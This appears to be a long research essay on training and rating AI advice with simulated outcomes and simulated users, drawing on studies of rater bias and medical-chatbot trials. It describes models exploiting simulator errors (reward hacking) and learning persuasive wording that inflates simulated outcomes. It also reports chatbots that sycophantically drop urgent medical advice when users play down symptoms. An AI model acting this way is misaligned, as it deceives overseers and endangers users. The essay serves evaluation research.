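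Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and shrinks unreliable estimates more. For these 100 outputs, that means dividing every apparent lead by ten. The developer then correctly expects a gain of 0.8, but still chooses the same output because the ranking hasn't changed.

Shrinking the estimates does change the choice when some outputs are harder to simulate than others. Suppose 50 of the outputs give cautious advice, for which the simulator's errors have a spread of 1, and 50 give bold advice, for which the spread is 3. True quality varies equally in both groups. On average, the best-looking bold output looks 7.1 better than average but is only 0.7 better, while the best-looking cautious one looks 3.2 better and is 1.6 better. A developer who takes the simulation at face value will almost always choose the bold one, so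 selection favours advice whose consequences the simulator predicts badly. Shrinking corrects this, but the developer has to know both error spreads, and measuring them requires real outcomes.

Reinforcement learning can search much harder than choosing among 100 outputs does. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theorem about this and defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality.

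The theorem rules out a coarse but safe simulator, meaning one that sometimes fails to tell two policies apart but never ranks a pair backwards, for any set of policies that contains all the small variations on some policy. The only exceptions are simulators that rank every policy exactly as reality does, and cases where all the policies have equal value, either in the simulator or in reality. The same is true if we consider only nearly optimal policies. For a finite list of policies, a coarse but safe *reward function* exists under mild conditions, but according to the paper, similar conditions don't guarantee a coarse but safe simulator.

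Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. Call a reversal large if the simulator and reality disagree about which policy is better, and each puts its own favourite ahead by more than ε. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, large reversals are impossible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no more than

½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With an error of 2% per step and a tolerance of ε = 1, the value of one perfect step, the effective horizon can be about 8. For an effective horizon of 100 at the same tolerance, the error per step would have to fall to about 0.01%.

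The theorem matters more for training than for a single rating. A rater who compares two outputs needs the simulator to be right only about that pair. The simulator may be right about most pairs, but training tends to push the model toward outputs that the simulator gets wrong.

Something similar happens when a language model plays the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained AI agents against a simulated user and varied how random its replies were. When the replies were nearly deterministic, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher, but the agent got worse at the actual task as it adapted to the simulator's quirks. The agent trained with more varied replies remained more competent.

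Dann and colleagues suggest a way to make simulators less misleading. One algorithm searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and another corrects the simulator for that policy. In their experiments on simple control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the situations that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the method needs real data on the policies that expose the simulator's faults. For career advice, that would mean having real people follow the advice with the most misleading simulations.

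Developers can also judge a simulator by the models it helps to train. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. When a language model simply role-played the user, the assistant earned more reward in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version 51% of the time, which was not a detectable improvement. When the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

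On a separate benchmark of real requests, the fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantage, about 13 percentage points, in open-ended work such as creative writing. It had no detectable advantage in maths or coding, where there tends to be a correct answer. Giving the role-playing model a personality and realistic opening messages narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Increasing model size brought a clear benefit for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-playing model.

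*MIMESIS* (2026) similarly reports that agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role when tested with each of nine other simulated users.

These simulators predict what a user says next, a much smaller task than predicting how advice turns out. Still, the results are some evidence against Liang and colleagues' expectation that simulated hindsight will improve as AI models become more capable. Part of the improvement may require data on what real people do.

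### When the simulator has to read the advice

Liang and colleagues' protection against a manipulative chatbot depends on keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. In the shop, this omission doesn't make the simulation less accurate, because the outcome depends only on which of four options the customer chooses.

Advice about resigning doesn't reduce to a short list like that, because what happens to the user depends on when she resigns, how she explains it to her manager, and what she plans to do if no offer comes. A simulator given only the fact that she resigned would predict the same outcome for a careful plan and a reckless one, so it couldn't help a rater choose between them.

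A simulator that reads the advice can distinguish the two plans, but the wording can also affect its predictions. A plan full of reassuring phrases may get a better simulated outcome than the same plan in plain words. In the ranking model, the adviser can then learn to increase b, so b is no longer a fixed fault of the simulator. Once b exceeds d, the worse advice ranks higher more often than not.

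*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's errors, and that a model in training can exploit this to win approval without succeeding at the task. An outcome simulator built on the same kind of language model could have the same weakness, and might describe whatever outcome the advice predicted.

A developer could reduce the problem by splitting the simulation in two. A user simulator reads the advice and produces a report of what the user does, and an outcome simulator reads only that report. The simulated user has to be open to persuasion, because real users are. If reassuring words would lead a real person to resign without savings, the simulated user should do the same, and the outcome simulator should then show the user running out of money. The adviser's optimism would affect the user's decision but not how employers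 and landlords respond.

This works only if the report leaves out the optimism. "She resigns with a solid plan and good prospects" passes on the adviser's judgement, while "she resigns on 1 June with $4,000 saved and no offer" gives the outcome simulator facts. But a report with only a few facts may leave out what made one plan better than the other. If the better plan included a tactful way of telling her manager, for example, the report needs to include what she said.

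To check for leaks, the developer could rewrite a piece of advice in several tones without changing what it recommends. If the simulated user does the same things each time but the friendlier versions lead to better simulated outcomes, the wording is affecting the outcome simulator. It is harder to check whether the simulated user responds to tone as a real person would, because that requires data on real people.

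Testing with a second simulator can also help. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with simulated users that the assistants hadn't trained with. Those trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with the role-playing models. But such a test can reveal only errors that the two simulators don't share, and language models trained on similar text probably share many.

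Splitting the simulation doesn't work when the output itself acts on the world. A letter to an opposing lawyer has its effect when the lawyer reads it, and the success of a research proposal depends on the details of the experiment it describes. In these cases, the outcome simulator needs the full text, including any persuasive phrasing the model learned in training.

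## How seeing an outcome changes a rater's judgement

Even if an outcome simulator had none of these faults and simulated each result as often as it would really happen, showing its results to raters could still make their ratings worse, because good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose the woman in the unhappy job resigns with a signed offer and a year's savings, and her new employer goes bankrupt a month later. The advice to resign was still good, because its quality depends on how likely each result was and how much each would matter to her, whichever one happened.

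An outcome can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, point out that a bad result may suggest that the decision-maker knew of a danger, and that a judge can learn from it how often similar decisions fail. But a single result is usually weak evidence. Suppose a rater thinks a piece of advice is equally likely to be completely safe or to fail one time in ten. After seeing it succeed once, she should lower the probability that it is risky from 50% to only 47%.

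### Outcome bias

People show *outcome bias* when the outcome of a decision changes their view of it more than is justified. To test for this, Baron and Hershey told people all the relevant probabilities, so that they couldn't learn anything about the decision from its outcome. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Of the eight students the experimenters asked afterwards, seven said outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

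The original study had only twenty students, but a much larger one found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the same heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the doctor made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. Only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and even they rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96). The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they probably resemble typical AI raters more than the students did.

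Neither experiment had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome. We therefore can't tell whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them, or how the participants would have compared with unaided raters.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to comparing two simulations, because its 40 students also learned what would have happened under the other choice. They judged the decision of a man who could take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated gambling at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So when a rater compares two simulated outcomes, an option can benefit from both its own good luck and the other option's bad luck.

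Outcomes also affected whom people trusted with later decisions. In the last experiment, students imagined that a classmate had twice picked a deck of cards for both of them. Drawing a red card won money. In one version, the classmate drew a losing card from a deck of unknown composition, sensibly switched to an ordinary deck, and lost again. Twelve of the 29 students in this group became less willing to let the classmate choose for them, and three became more willing. In another version, the classmate won with the unknown deck, which was a reason to stay with it, but switched and won again. Thirteen students became more willing and one less willing, although this classmate had made the worse decision.

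### Hindsight and detail

Outcome bias occurs even when people know the probabilities. *Hindsight bias* changes their view of the probabilities, making an outcome seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. People read short accounts of events such as an 1814 British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were also told, often falsely, that one of four possible outcomes had happened. On average, they gave that outcome a probability 10.8 percentage points higher than people who had read only the account. When Fischhoff asked other people who had been told an outcome to answer as if they didn't know it, the gap was still 9.2 points.

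In Fischhoff's data, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If simulations had the same effect, a rater who read about a disaster that had a 10% chance would think its chance had been about 18%. She might then blame the adviser for missing a danger that had been much less obvious than it now seemed.

Replications of hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no reliable difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a related success by Chen and colleagues, with an effect of 0.40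 on judgements about the future. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain, especially for simulated outcomes, which raters know haven't happened.

Some hindsight bias may also be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which people misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth but got better at estimating new things. Raters who see many accurate simulations might become better at predicting outcomes without them.

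The way a simulator describes an outcome can also affect a rater's judgement. Language models usually write simulated outcomes as stories, and adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely to be true. In 1982, psychologists asked students for the probability that a flood would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America the following year. The average answer was 2.2%. Other students gave an average of 3.1% for an earthquake in California causing such a flood, even though that is only one of the ways the flood could happen.

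Experts at a forecasting conference mistakenly rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. Later replications suggest that the effect depends on the scenario.

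A simulation in which the woman loses her new job because a named client cancels a contract may therefore seem more likely than one in which she loses it with no cause given. If the simulator writes a more specific story for one output than for the other, the rater may take that story more seriously for no good reason. Asking the simulator for the same level of detail in both would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

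### One simulated run of each

Even a rater with none of these biases can misjudge advice if she sees too few of its possible outcomes. Suppose advice A leaves the user better off by 1 unit in 90% of cases and worse off by 20 units in the other 10%. Its average value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. Advice B always has a value of 0, so it is better on average. But a rater who sees one accurate simulation of each and picks the better result will prefer A 90% of the time.

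The rater reports correctly which simulated user did better, but her choice doesn't record by how much. If raters prefer output A to output B 90% of the time, hiring more raters would make that figure more precise but wouldn't show the size of the difference in outcomes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference gives A a reward ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than B's. In the idealised case, training with strength β = 1 then makes A nine times as common relative to B as it was before, and β = 2 makes it 81 times as common.

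The same method penalises sensible long shots. Advice that leaves the user 1 point worse off in 90% of cases and 20 points better off in the rest is worth +1.1 points on average, but it loses nine comparisons in ten to advice that changes nothing. A model trained this way might discourage people from applying for jobs they probably won't get, even when applying has almost no downside.

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments avoided this problem because buying a given television always had the same result. Career advice can lead to many different results, so one simulated run is not enough to judge it.

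### Ways of presenting simulated outcomes

A developer could show several runs of each piece of advice. How much this helps depends on what the rater does with them. This table gives the probability that she correctly prefers B:

| Runs of each | If she adds up the results | If she counts which advice wins more runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 88% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | 98% | Under 0.1% |

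If a rater counts which output wins more often, extra runs make her judgement worse. A rater who adds up the results instead still needs seven runs of each output to be right more often than not. If the disaster had a 1% chance and caused a loss of 200, she would need 69 of each. At two minutes per run, reading seven runs of each takes 28 minutes, and reading 69 of each takes more than four and a half hours.

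A summary such as "of 100 people who follow this advice, 90 end up slightly better off and 10 lose their homes" is much quicker to read than 100 separate outcomes. No single outcome stands out, so outcome bias should have less effect. Counts also seem easier to understand than percentages. When psychologists asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because the first group includes it. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men were in each group. Psychologists disagree about whether counts improve people's reasoning or just make the question clearer, but either would help a rater.

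Breaking down a risk too finely may undo some of this benefit. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines evidence that people judge an outcome less likely when they learn the probability of each path to it. A small group of people who gave extremely low answers drove much of the effect. To be safe, if there are five ways of losing a home at 2% each, a summary should give the total risk of 10% before listing them. The rater also has to trust whatever sorted the runs into categories, probably another language model.

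Alternatively, the developer could search for bad outcomes and show one next to a typical run. The rater then sees the disaster, but she also needs to know how likely it is. If A failed only once in a thousand cases, it would be worth +0.98 on average, but she would see the same two runs. Even if she knows the right probability, she may give the disaster too much weight, as the students did when they knew about the 8% death rate. This method probably makes raters too cautious, which may be acceptable when the harm is irreversible.

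The developer could also ask raters to score how good each outcome would be for the user, without telling them which advice produced it. A computer averages the scores for each piece of advice. Raters no longer judge a decision, so outcome bias doesn't arise, and a rater can work on one run at a time. But A's scores vary so much that it takes about 130 random runs before their average is two standard errors below zero. Sampling bad cases deliberately and weighting them by their probability would require far fewer runs.

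The scoring scale also has to allow for very bad outcomes. Suppose raters use a five-point scale on which 3 means no change. They give A's usual result a 4 and its disaster a 1, the minimum. A then averages 3.7, which is higher than B's 3. A would score below B only if the disaster counted for more than nine times as much as the usual gain. A developer could ask raters how many usual gains would make up for the disaster. This adds only one question, but people may struggle to answer it consistently. Like hindsight feedback, scoring outcomes also misses lies that happen to do no harm.

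A developer can also have the rater score the advice both before and after reading the outcome, which might add a minute. The first score records an opinion she may not be able to recall later. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. With both scores, the developer can show different raters different outcomes of the same advice and measure how much their opinions depend on luck.

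Giving a score before seeing the outcome may also make the rater less swayed by it. Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating. In the heart case with the doctor, the outcome shifted their ratings by 0.90 points, compared with 1.36 in Aiyer and colleagues' study, where nobody saw both versions. The studies differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. A rater who sticks to her first score will also fail to correct it when it was wrong. The developer still has to choose which score to train on. Training on the first score favours persuasive advice, while training on the score given after the outcome favours advice that turned out well by luck.

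### When the simulator's probabilities are wrong

None of these methods corrects a simulator that misjudges how likely a disaster is. A is worse than B only if its chance of disaster is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If the true chance is 10% but the simulator puts it at 4%, A appears to be worth +0.16 on average. As with any biased simulator, more runs make the rater more likely to choose the wrong answer. With 1,000 runs, a rater who adds up the results will prefer A about 88% of the time. Disasters will also get too little weight, whether they are deliberately sampled or are among the scored outcomes. Scoring the advice before and after seeing an outcome might show that the rater had expected more danger, but not whether she or the simulator was right.

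Showing the rater the break-even point instead of the simulator's probability may help: "A is better only if fewer than 1 in 21 people who follow it lose their homes." She then has to judge only whether the real risk is above or below that figure. This is easy if the risk is obviously tiny or large, but telling 4% from 10% takes data. Among 100 real people who followed A, usually between 7 and 13 would lose their homes if the risk were 10%, and between 2 and 6 if it were 4%. A developer could therefore probably discover the simulator's mistake from 100 real cases, but only after about ten of those people had lost their homes.

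## Medical guidance and simulated patients

It takes years to find out how often people who follow some advice lose their homes, but a developer can see within minutes what a person takes from a reply and decides to do. Medical chatbots are a good place to study these decisions, since doctors can often agree on what the person should have decided. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such decisions with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024 and then repeated with simulated patients.

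### Good answers that didn't reach people

Three doctors wrote ten cases and revised them until they all agreed on what each patient should do. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each case might involve.

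Each participant played the patient in one or two cases, chose an option and named the conditions behind the choice. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website they trusted. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least one of the named conditions was on the doctors' list. They also gave the cases directly to the models.

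| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them, because it favours long lists. People named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that names five has more chances to be right.

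The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, apparently because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Many people also failed to use a correct suggestion once they had it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In people's final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, so people were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

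A rater who read only the models' replies would have missed most of this. A simulation could in principle reveal it, but only if the simulated patient forgot symptoms and overlooked good suggestions about as often as real people do.

### Patients played by GPT-4o

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played every patient, with instructions to act as someone with no medical knowledge, use plain words and invent no new symptoms. It talked to one of the three models until it had answered the same two questions. Ten runs for each combination of case and model produced 300 conversations.

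The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions. They reproduced none of the drop in choosing what to do, since they were right about as often as the models alone. This is probably because the simulated patient had the whole case in its prompt and passed on the symptoms that mattered. GPT-4o also has extensive medical knowledge, and telling it to act as though it didn't is unlikely to remove all the effects.

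The simulated patients also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten patients chose the right option or none did. This undermines the idea of showing raters a count of outcomes instead of a single story, and running more simulations wouldn't correct it. If GPT-4o's patients always go to hospital, the summary will read "100 of 100 people go to hospital", and a rater won't learn that many real people would stay at home.

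Still, a simulator that gets the rates wrong might get the order right. To check how the two sets of results compared, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model across the ten cases:

real users' accuracy = a + b × simulated patients' accuracy.

If the simulation matched reality exactly, a would be 0 and b would be 1. For choosing what to do, b was 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. Only GPT-4o's range (0.33 ± 0.25) excluded zero. For naming conditions, b was −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models in the same order.

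Suppose a rater sees that simulated patients using GPT-4o always choose correctly in one case and never do in another. With b = 0.33, her best guess should be that real people's accuracy differs by 33 percentage points between the two cases, not 100. This shrinks the apparent difference, as Smith and Winkler's remedy does for overestimated options. With b near zero, the simulated result should not affect her prediction.

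A low b doesn't always mean that the simulator ranks cases badly. Suppose real people are right 65% of the time in five easy cases and 25% of the time in five hard ones, and a simulated patient always does what the majority would do. The simulated patient would then be right in all the easy cases and none of the hard ones, giving b = 0.40 even though it ranks every easy case above every hard one. This could partly explain the results for choosing what to do, since many of the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. The results for naming conditions are harder to explain this way, although with only ten cases per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest positive relationship.

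The experiment compared cases, whereas a rater usually compares two replies to the same patient. Some of the simulator's errors would then affect both replies equally and cancel, but others would hide the important difference between the replies. Two participants wrote to GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this case were signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one of the two to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

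A chatbot that asks whether a symptom started suddenly could save the life of a patient who forgot to mention that it did. If a simulated patient always reports the sudden onset without being asked, the question adds no information, so a rater who relied on the simulation would have no reason to prefer the chatbot that asks.

### Simulated customers against real ones

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Bean and colleagues used only one prompt. Studies outside medicine have tried many more simulators. Two used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps customers with tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. A program checks whether the store's or airline's database ends up in the right state, so the researchers can directly compare the agent's success with simulated and real customers.

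Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the customer simulator could raise an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67% to 76%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with them.

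Part of that second gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a 20% chance of success would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Across difficulty levels, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If medical simulators have a similar weakness, a developer who relies on them could choose a chatbot that works worst for patients whose speech the simulator imitates badly.

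Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. People held back details, while the simulators tended to be polite and give everything at once. People also wrote more short messages, which made up 29% of their total compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

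The researchers combined six measures of similarity to people into a score out of 100, covering how the simulators talked, how often the agent succeeded with them and how they rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, which is a concern for methods like RLHS, where a language model both plays the user and gives the rating.

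Each of these studies kept the agent fixed when comparing people with simulators. They therefore show that simulated customers make an agent look better or worse than it is, but not whether relying on them would lead to choosing the worse of two agents. Zhou and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to clinical conversations.

People who receive medical guidance also have to decide whether to rely on it, which τ-bench doesn't test. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up. They relied on the agent 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain, depending on the topic, and 6% to 15% of the time when it sounded unsure.

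Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same choices to language models. The most accurate model's rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and the researchers estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

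One of the larger models was off by 31 points on the rates, but it put the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87). However, anyone who knew that people trust confident answers more than hesitant ones would get most of that order right. Such a simulator might still help a rater compare a confident reply with a hesitant one, but it would be much less useful for two replies with similar wording. The study used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

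### Learning from real users

Supporters of simulation can reply that most of these simulators were general-purpose models given a short description of the user, and that real data would improve them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, tried to improve the description using real conversations. A model reads a conversation and describes what the user wanted and how they behaved, such as whether they gave all their requirements at the start or one at a time. A simulator follows this description in a new conversation with an assistant, and a language-model judge compares the result with the original. The first model then uses the judge's comments to improve the description.

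Training a small model on such corrections raised the similarity score from 3.41 to 4.95 out of 10. Descriptions by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model without this training, led to a score of 3.90. The untrained small model reached 6.10 when it revised each description ten times using the judge's comments. This supports the view that information about real people matters more for simulators than general ability.

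These gains come from recreating a conversation that the model had already read when it wrote the description. Mehri and colleagues also used descriptions of how 147 people behaved in one conversation to simulate them in another. This worked modestly better than using a description of a different person. The behaviour that matters for medical guidance may be even harder to infer, because how someone asks a chatbot for help with an essay probably reveals little about whether they will go to hospital with chest pain.

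The evidence that better simulators lead to better assistants is mixed. Suh and colleagues trained a better assistant with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, however, four models fine-tuned to act like users or people scored between 47 and 67, below the best general-purpose models. The researchers attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. When they rewrote another simulator's prompt to include their findings about real customers, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

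Real data are particularly scarce in medicine. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares virtual patients with actors who play patients for medical students, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. Other studies test whether virtual patients seem real. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues built 44 virtual patients for *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), and people did worse than chance at telling their responses from those of real patients. In *VeriSim* (2026), which makes simulated patients communicate less clearly, evaluators rated the patients' realism 4.05 out of 5 on average. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency physicians talked to 48 virtual patients and rated, among other things, whether each one's memory was as good or bad as the designers intended.

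These checks are reasonable for a training tool, since a medical student mainly needs a believable patient to practise on. They are weaker evidence that a simulator can predict behaviour. A doctor can tell whether a forgetful patient is believable, but a predictive simulator must also match how often real patients forget symptoms and which ones they forget. A set of virtual patients could pass every realism test and still mention the sudden headache twice as often as real people do.

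### Finding failures without predicting rates

A believable simulated patient can be enough if the developer only wants to find out what might go wrong. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. Local experts who had examined real conversations with each chatbot helped design simulated users with the same languages, habits and constraints as real users, such as being unable to miss a day's work. The simulated users revealed their symptoms gradually over up to ten turns, and often played them down.

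The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms, even though the user gave no new medical information. One agreed that a baby's reduced movements at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the user suggested that babies sleep a lot. Another agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light. The problem appeared both in general-purpose models and in one fine-tuned for medicine.

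A medically trained rater can mark these replies down without knowing what happened to the baby or the child, because accepted practice is to seek care immediately. The simulation only has to produce something a real user might write. Raters who saw only the first exchange would have approved of the chatbot, so here the simulated user gives them information they need.

The simulated conversations don't show how common the problem is. Simulated users are too cooperative by default, so the researchers wrote resistance into the scenarios. The share of simulated conversations that go wrong therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices. Most of the study's authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the method, or for organisations that run or host the chatbots. These affiliations would be a serious worry if the researchers were estimating a rate, but they matter less for a transcript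 that any doctor can assess.

### What doctors agree on and what happens to patients

Most of these medical studies use doctors' judgement as ground truth. Bean and colleagues counted participants' choices as correct if they matched what three doctors had agreed on, and nobody in the experiment was ill. This makes the rater's task much easier, because the simulation only has to predict the patient's decision accurately. That decision is then checked against the accepted standard, so nobody has to predict the course of the disease. But a reply that leads people to the approved decision might still make little difference to their health.

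Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI tool that checked their notes. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). It advised clinicians rather than patients, so the trial can't show what happens when people consult a chatbot at home.

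Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the care more highly when the clinician had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at OpenAI, had earlier studied 39,849 visits to the same network of clinics. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here*.

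But in the trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The difference was not statistically significant.

There are at least two possible explanations for why the experts' ratings improved but patients' outcomes didn't detectably improve. One is that the ratings overstated the benefit. The tool also led clinicians to write fuller notes, and reviewers may judge care more favourably when the notes explain it well. The other is that patients did benefit, but the trial was too small to show it. If the tool cut the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, even a simple trial would need about 21,600 patients for an 80% chance of detecting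 the difference. The expert ratings are a *surrogate outcome*, an early result used in place of the one that matters, and this trial can't establish how good a substitute they are.

A developer checking an outcome simulator against patients' health would face the same difficulty. If 98% of patients do well under either piece of advice, a simulator that always predicts success will be right 98% of the time but won't help a rater choose between the two.

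The simulator would also have to predict what clinicians do with the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinicians' decision was unjustified 72% of the time. Trained professionals also fail to make full use of good advice, so a simulation in which they followed it would overstate the benefit.

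Two weeks may also be too short for harm to show. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and prescribed medication. She said the child would have gone home without the tool. The harm from missing such a defect might not appear for months or years, so a rater who saw only the first 14 days could easily conclude that sending the child home had been fine.

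## Personal advice whose results take years

For some personal advice, even a year of follow-up would miss most of what matters. Suppose a man in Leeds asks a chatbot whether to quit his job and move to Canada, where his partner lives. If he goes, he might need a year to find suitable work, several more to make close friends, and longer still to learn whether the relationship will last. By then he may also care about different things, so a rater comparing "go now" with "wait a year" has to allow for that change as well as the delay.

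### Two to three weeks after the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial to test what people do with a chatbot's advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2,302 participants were a representative sample of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about their mood and well-being before and straight after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

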